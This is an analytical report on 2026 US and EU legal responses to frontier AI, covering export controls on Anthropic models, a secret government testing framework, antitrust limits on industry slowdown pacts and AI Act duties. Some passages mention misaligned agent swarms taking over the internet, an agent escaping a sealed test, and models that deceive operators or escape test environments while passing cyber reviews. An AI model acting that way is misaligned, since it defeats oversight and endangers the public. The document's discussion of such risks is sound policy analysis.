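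Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. To justify a worldwide shutdown under these provisions, the department had to make several further assumptions, some much weaker than others.

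The order depended on treating an AI model as something export law covers. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 had controlled model weights, the numbers that training produces, but the Trump administration was not enforcing it. The department could argue that a model that writes working exploits supplies technology for developing "intrusion software", which the regulations already control.

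The department also had to treat remote use as an export, which is harder to defend. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, text travels in both directions but the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the department's website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. However, courts give unpassed bills little weight, since a legislator may only want to settle a doubt about existing law.

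Commerce could defend the narrower claim that the model's output is the export. If Fable 5 sent working attack code to someone in another country, controlled technology might well have crossed the border. But this reasoning would not justify requiring a licence for a foreign user who wanted a contract summarised, and the letter covered both cases.

The order has a stronger legal basis for covering foreigners inside the United States. Under the long-standing "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says the Biden administration generally left this rule out of its controls on emerging technology because it would disrupt American businesses.

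Finally, the risk had to be broad enough to justify the letter's scope. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might plausibly want these models, given the models' reported hacking skills. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and the letter also covered people with no link to them, such as a nurse in Denmark. The government could reply that users can easily hide where they are. That would support stricter checks on users, but it is a weaker justification for banning people whose nationality is known and raises no concern.

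Section 4817 also raises a procedural problem. Its controls apply to technologies identified through an interagency process, which the statute says must include public comment. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the June episode ever appeared in the Federal Register. The department had listed artificial intelligence as a candidate technology in a 2018 notice, but that category covers the whole field, which makes it a weak basis for controlling two named products.

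### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform around Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also has employees in Canada, who would have lost access under the letter even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

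News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave it a strong argument that the case was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to stop. Legion could answer that a defendant cannot escape judgment simply by pausing the challenged conduct. The Supreme Court applied that principle in a 2024 case about the federal no-fly list, and required the government to show that it would not repeat the conduct. Lutnick's letter of 26 June would help Legion, because in it he reserved the right to adjust the controls if circumstances changed.

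Even a live case would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff can then argue only that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that the first kind of claim rarely succeeds. The legal theory behind the June letter may survive even if it is weak, because few people can get a court to examine it.

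### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, its testing measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies and told them the text would stay private.

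Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Techdirt, relaying Axios, reports that developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. The government tests the model's hacking abilities against the classified standard and shares the model with federal agencies and selected companies. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer could therefore avoid review by publishing a model's weights, even though nobody can recall the model once it has spread. The exclusion also keeps the review from reaching the leading Chinese models, which are mostly open.

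Several terms remain unknown, including which models count as covered and who qualifies as a trusted partner. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework might also restrict companies from sharing models with foreign governments, such as those that run their own safety tests. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a concern that developers who were not at the briefing may not volunteer for a process they know little about.

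The government has a good reason to keep some of the testing framework secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that attackers who knew exactly which exploits the government tests for would learn something about what it can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress. The risk of helping attackers also does not explain why the definition of a covered model must be secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that hiding such basic terms invites suspicion of favouritism whenever a company wins or loses approval.

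Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the documents, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The first release was 132 pages long, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost everything of substance blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House later refused to produce key documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information). Neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place.

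### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration says that no developer needs permission. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and companies choose whether to submit a model. The administration describes the June letter as a separate response to a specific security problem, and says Lutnick withdrew it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Some participants are satisfied with the reviews. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

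Critics from different political camps think the threat of another letter leaves no real choice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor it was a "de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, says its writer predicted this when Trump signed the order. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction on GPT-5.6 as the sign that the government was not simply singling out Anthropic.

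Some of the strongest evidence for the critics comes from after the controls ended. From 30 June Anthropic did not need a licence to give anyone Mythos 5, but it said it was coordinating with the government on access for more partners. In the second half of July the National Law Review reported that only approved American institutions could use the model. Anthropic was waiting for official agreement that no published rule required, although it also had its own reasons for caution, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

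Ordinary licensing also gives applicants rights. A drug company that meets the published standard can demand approval and sue if the regulator refuses. AI developers got no standard, deadline or right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, and suggests that officials were less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic for resisting military uses of Claude. The government treated OpenAI similarly two weeks later, which makes that motive less likely but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received a legal order.

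In June, the government held back particular models from two companies. It is less certain whether every frontier developer now needs government approval, because no company is publicly known to have refused a review and released its model anyway. Officials' response to such a release would settle much of the question.

Others criticise the order for demanding too little. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created a workable structure but failed to make it mandatory. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical evidence.

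### Whether an agency could require prior approval

An agency can require prior approval only if a statute gives it the power. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked such a statute, and the June order does not name one. The Export Control Reform Act is the obvious candidate, but selling access to an American citizen in Ohio is not an export. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans during the June controls, so the department's power over domestic releases would shrink as identity checks improved.

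A court might also apply the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The power to decide when each new frontier model may go on sale would probably qualify, and the 2018 act does not mention AI models. The government's best reply is that the doctrine does not suit national security, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025. In February 2026 the court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so its force against an export order is unsettled.

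### Whether Congress could require it

Congress could supply the missing authority, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for the largest developers. Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce easily covers products that companies sell nationwide, but the Bill of Rights would constrain such a law more than the limits of that power would.

The First Amendment makes courts especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would harm national security. If releasing a model is speech, courts would bring the same suspicion to a law that requires a licence to release one.

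Whether model weights are speech remains unsettled. During the 1990s the government required export licences for encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that this was an unlawful prior restraint on a mathematician's source code. The court later withdrew the opinion for rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules before judges settled the matter. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed Congress to restrict what the code does. Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, because no human writes or reads them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers their status unclear but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

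Free-speech protection may differ from one activity to another. Publishing weights for anyone to study resembles publishing a document. Renting out access to a model resembles running a service, although users could claim a right to receive what it writes. Training a model communicates nothing until someone uses it. A law that required approval for training, or for dangerous abilities such as writing exploits, would be easier to defend than one that let officials object to a model's opinions. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok, partly because Congress had acted on national security grounds unrelated to the content of the videos.

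According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy analyst Dean Ball considers these the most important legal questions in AI and wants to know who outside the labs could bring such a case. A customer like Legion might be able to. The labs have a good deal to lose by suing the government, because they need its cooperation for each new release.

Much would depend on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify any ban, with prompt review by a judge. The rules are looser for content-neutral licensing, but officials still need adequate standards to guide them, and a court must be able to review their decisions. If a court found that speech was at stake, a secret benchmark with undefined terms would be hard to defend under either test. A statute with a published threshold and a 30-day limit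 would be much easier to defend.

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause separately bars the government from taking liberty or property without fair procedure, but an applicant for a new licence usually has no property in it yet. A developer whose model is already on sale, with contracts in force, has a stronger claim. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a naval site. The court held that the government must show such a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, even when national security is involved. Officials can act first in a real emergency if a hearing follows promptly. The 12 June letter looks doubtful under these rules because it gave Anthropic no details of the danger. To avoid such disputes, a licensing law would have to say when a developer acquires a right to release its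 model and what the developer can do if officials refuse.

Supporters of strict control sometimes compare AI with nuclear energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may run a reactor without a licence, and information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person doesn't work for a government. The act shows that Congress can require prior approval for a whole industry. Unlike the June process, the act's licensing process has published criteria and lets affected people demand a hearing.

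The secrecy rules are a poorer model. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later after others had published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rules were constitutional. Nuclear weapons research also began inside a secret government programme, and a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that officials can guard, whereas AI research developed in open journals and private companies. Classifying it would mean restraining thousands of scientists from publishing, and scientific papers are clearly speech. A licence for very large training runs would avoid most of that difficulty.

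### Effects on releases, training and internal use

The June letter's effect on access is easy to measure. The effect differed a good deal between groups.

| Group | Access to Fable 5 | Access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Lost for 19 days | Never had it |
| Approved American organisations | Lost for 19 days | Lost for about 14 days |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Barred for 18 days | Barred for 14 days |
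| Anthropic's American employees | Not barred | Not barred |

Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch 12 days after its limited one. If a review under the August framework took the full 30 days and none of that time overlapped with the developer's own testing, it would delay a model by roughly a quarter of the 3.6 months that time horizons currently take to double. Some of the testing probably does overlap, and a rival company's models might be available in the meantime.

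The letter did not restrict training. Anthropic could continue to build new models, and its American staff could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to help. But the letter barred foreign employees from using the two models, which partly restricted internal deployment. If a quarter of the research staff were foreign nationals without permanent residence, and losing the best model cut their output by 30% for 14 days, Anthropic would have lost about one day of research. If those employees had been unable to work at all, it would have lost three and a half days. These shares are invented, and a missing specialist can hold up a whole team, but the order's direct effect on research was probably a delay of a few days.

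Some indirect effects are harder to estimate. Engineers spent part of June building the new classifier and dealing with officials instead of doing other work. But computing power that had served Fable 5 customers may have become free for research, although many of those customers presumably switched to an older Claude model.

Anthropic now gives officials earlier access to its safeguards as well as its models, and it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Both companies resumed sales only after talks with the government, which gives developers a strong reason to show officials a model before launch. Government review has so far focused mainly on hacking. The order's classified test covers cyber capabilities, so a model that deceives its operators or escapes from its test environment could still pass.

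Forecasts of wider damage have less support. Anthropic warned on 12 June that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, but the government did not apply it to everyone. RANE predicted that the restrictions would slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot must have done most of the work before the June letter, so the order can't explain the model's ability, though it may have helped Moonshot find customers. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said at a G7 lunch in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, its own AI companies would suffer. A foreign business that agrees with him might pay for a second supplier, which would leave American developers less revenue for research.

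The framework may most affect what companies do before a release. The executive order ties its 30 days to a planned release to partners, so a model kept for internal deployment is not reviewed. However, The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising Axios, says that company employees face limits on using a new model during the review. If that is correct, and if the limits cover research staff, a review could delay work on the model's successor as well as the model's sale. Developers would then have a reason to put off submitting a model until they had finished using it for their own research.

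## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and acknowledged that agreeing to do so might get them into legal trouble. American antitrust law dates from 1890, and its drafters had oil and railway trusts in mind. It exists to keep companies competing, and it treats an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as a harm to customers. It can therefore keep AI development fast by making a joint slowdown legally risky.

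### The September calls for a slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to help build its own successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

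Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Antitrust law matters mainly for the limits that companies would set together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists what these limits might cover, including training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei called some of this coordination "legally challenging" and said it would need government support.

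Three rivals backed a slower pace the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. President Trump did not agree. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" and dismissed the idea of AI destroying the world as a "hoax".

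### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date the alleged agreement mainly to 12 September, when the other leaders answered Amodei's essay. They say it began with a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

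The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to a private pact. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

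Press coverage has dealt mainly with the filing, and the companies had not commented a day later. Defendants usually ask the judge to dismiss such a case before the two sides exchange evidence. Here they would probably argue that there was no agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by the companies isn't enough. The subscribers could cite *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had all received and acted on the same written proposal, even though there was no proof that they had spoken to one another.

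But supporting a slower pace in general is different from promising to adopt one. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Public statements have been weak evidence of an agreement before. Airline passengers sued Delta and AirTran in 2009, claiming that executives had used public calls with investors to coordinate baggage fees. The judge let the case proceed but ruled for the airlines in 2017.

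Even a weak case can deter a company, because the potential damages are large. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a year of slower progress makes the service worth 5% less to them. Each loses $12, for a total of $600 million. Antitrust law triples the damages to $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs can collect the full amount from any one company in the agreement. A company that saw a 10% chance of paying the full amount would face an expected cost of $180 million for joining, while most of the benefit of a safer pace would go to the public. Real plaintiffs would struggle to prove a loss like this, since they would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement.

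### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it.

Courts judge reasonableness in two main ways. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement existed. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and a court will not consider the rivals' reasons for making them. The Justice Department can also prosecute the rivals as criminals. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, the defendants can answer that it also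 helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

An agreement to develop AI more slowly resembles an agreement to limit output, which makes customers pay more for the same product. If the leading laboratories agree to hold back better models, their customers pay the same for a worse service. Regulators have acted against agreements to limit technical progress before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

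The carmakers were holding back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas AI laboratories that agreed to slow down would be trying to prevent harm. That is an important moral difference, but American courts have given it little legal weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to quote prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful. In 1990 the court also ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their pay, although the lawyers said that higher pay would improve the defence.

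The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason may be less decisive for a pacing agreement than Holland & Knight suggest. Under the engineers' decision, even a court using the rule of reason would look for benefits to competition, and fewer catastrophes would not count as one by themselves. The laboratories would have to show that cooperating on safety helps competition, for instance because customers could not judge a model's safety without some joint arrangement. That argument is plausible for a common safety test but weak for an agreement to delay.

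### Sharing research, agreeing on a test and delaying training

Sharing safety research is the easiest case to defend. If OpenAI tells Google how an agent escaped from a sealed test, both can improve their defences and neither has to change its plans. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with both on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The risk grows when a safety briefing also discloses when a model will be ready or how much computing power it will take. Rivals could use those facts to slow down together without promising to.

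A common test carries more risk, and how much depends on what the companies agree to do with the results. If three companies developed and published a test of hacking skills and let each developer decide what to do with its score, courts would probably accept it, because it would help buyers compare products. If the companies also agreed that nobody may sell a model that fails, they would be deciding what customers can buy. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set the pass mark can influence whether a competitor's model passes. In a similar case, a manufacturer's officials helped draft an engineering society's reply to an inquiry, which made a new competitor's boiler safety device look dangerous, and the Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982.

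The hardest case is an agreement to delay training. Suppose the four defendants promised one another not to begin any run above 10^27 FLOP for six months. Because they would not be sharing research or creating a test, they could not claim that the promise served a joint project. A judge might hesitate to apply the per se rule to such an unfamiliar agreement, and the defendants could argue that a training run is not yet a product. But the purpose of the promise would be to delay better models. A promise to wait only until each defendant had passed an independent safety check would look more like a standard. The defense would still be weak if the defendants had chosen the check because it caused delay.

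### Exemptions, guidance, public standards and separate decisions

There are four ways round the problem, and they protect companies to very different degrees.

| Remedy | Who must act | Protection from private suits | Whether it could cover a joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, if Congress says so |
| Guidance | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None directly | Unlikely |
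| Government-led standard | Congress, or an agency with power from Congress | Yes, for what the standard requires | Yes |
| Separate decisions | Each company | Yes, if they are truly independent | No |

An exemption would protect companies most directly, but it has little support in Washington. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Lehane's view that no waiver is needed could still be right about conversations, since a slowdown needs far more legal protection than an exchange of findings.

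Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, objected that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption were asking for protection from challengers. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez of the smaller AI company Cohere similarly argues that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their models' abilities, but would not let them agree on a pace of development.

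Congress has given research ventures partial protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a joint venture by the rule of reason, and members who notify the government in advance owe only actual damages rather than triple damages. The act would suit a shared safety laboratory, but it does not generally protect members who restrict one another's research outside the venture, which is the purpose of a pacing agreement.

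Guidance from regulators would be quicker. The Justice Department and FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to address AI safety specifically. Meanwhile, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern.

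Woodward also pointed to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance is also weak here because it describes what the agencies plan to do and does not bind the subscribers or the judge in their case.

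In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether rivals who agree to slow new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection from antitrust law. The most common answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that they need no exemption but that guidance would help. One respondent said industries have long used safety as an excuse to set anticompetitive standards. Another thought Congress should regulate AI directly because the main developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber chose the panel and published extracts without a count, so the answers are more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

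Several panel members expected the rule of reason to handle genuine safety work. Another objected that regulators should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and that the engineers' decision arguably forbids it. If that objection is right, guidance can reassure companies about shared research and tests, but it can't make a joint delay lawful.

A government-led standard avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not making a private agreement. The Supreme Court has also protected companies' right to lobby for a statute together since 1961. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. The Defense Production Act has also allowed the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and given the participants an antitrust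 defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Both routes need the government's support, and Trump said in September that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

Companies can still decide separately to slow down, which the subscribers accept. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. OpenAI paused training in September without a pact. Altman said the next week that OpenAI's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The competitive pressure that the July statement described weakens this remedy, because a company that waits alone can lose customers and staff to those that don't.

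It is uncertain how much antitrust law adds to that pressure. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a possible example, in which American laboratories were not working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' abilities, although the copying hurts them all. But there is little public evidence that companies have agreed to slow down and then dropped the plan on legal advice. They also had other reasons to keep going. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have played down the danger of runaway AI, so even with an antitrust waiver, Meta might not have joined a pact, and the companies that did would have risked losing business to Meta.

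### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on its models' abilities and alignment, including measures to stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
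- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that each company chooses its own auditor and methods. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps it calls for.

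The four layers raise few antitrust questions, because each company runs its own controls and nobody promises to delay a model. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings are riskier. While discussing how to audit training runs, the companies could start discussing when to begin them. With Nvidia present, they could also agree that it should sell advanced chips only to developers that meet their standards. That could shut out newcomers, and a court might treat it as a boycott. There is no sign that they have discussed such an agreement.

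Trump's signature would not protect companies that agreed to slow down from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep its price up argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

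On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further than the Accord. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, or skill at predicting text. Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that a weaker model can score better on perplexity than a stronger one, and warned that the measure is easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

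Antitrust law does not stop two companies from debating a measurement in public. An agreed ceiling would raise antitrust concerns, because the companies would be promising one another not to improve their products beyond a certain level. They could defend it as a safety standard, since a developer could pass the ceiling by proving its safeguards. The strength of that defense would depend largely on who judged the proof, because rivals with a vote on whether a competitor could move ahead would have a commercial reason to refuse.

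Verifying compliance makes the legal problem worse. A safety pact does little if members can secretly break it, so its supporters want published figures and evaluators inside each company. Price-fixing cartels need the same kind of information to catch members who cheat, and courts are suspicious of rivals who exchange it. The laboratories could lower the risk by sending their figures to a public body and letting it set the limits, but that body would need authority from Congress to enforce those limits.

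## The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already enforce safety duties on developers of the most capable models. It can demand a developer's records, test its models and fine it, and in serious cases it can take a model off the European market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, two years after the AI Act came into force. By December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their outcome may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that causes harm before its developer releases it.

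### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much compute its training used.

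The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties, which are mostly paperwork. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, provide information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

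Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to test directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. Good safeguards are not a ground for exemption, because the Commission considers that the risk still exists and needs to be managed. It also expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change as models improve. A developer that trains a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP in 2027 may therefore have a better case for exemption than one that did so in 2024.

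The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will cross it. Companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so the guidelines call for them to estimate the run's total compute before it begins, and a notification can come before any training. The notification contains the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of the method. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before it starts training.

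### The Article 55 duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 contains the heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model
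- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

The evaluation duty is unusual. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen other countries and found none that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too high. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to convince the Commission that their own methods are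 adequate.

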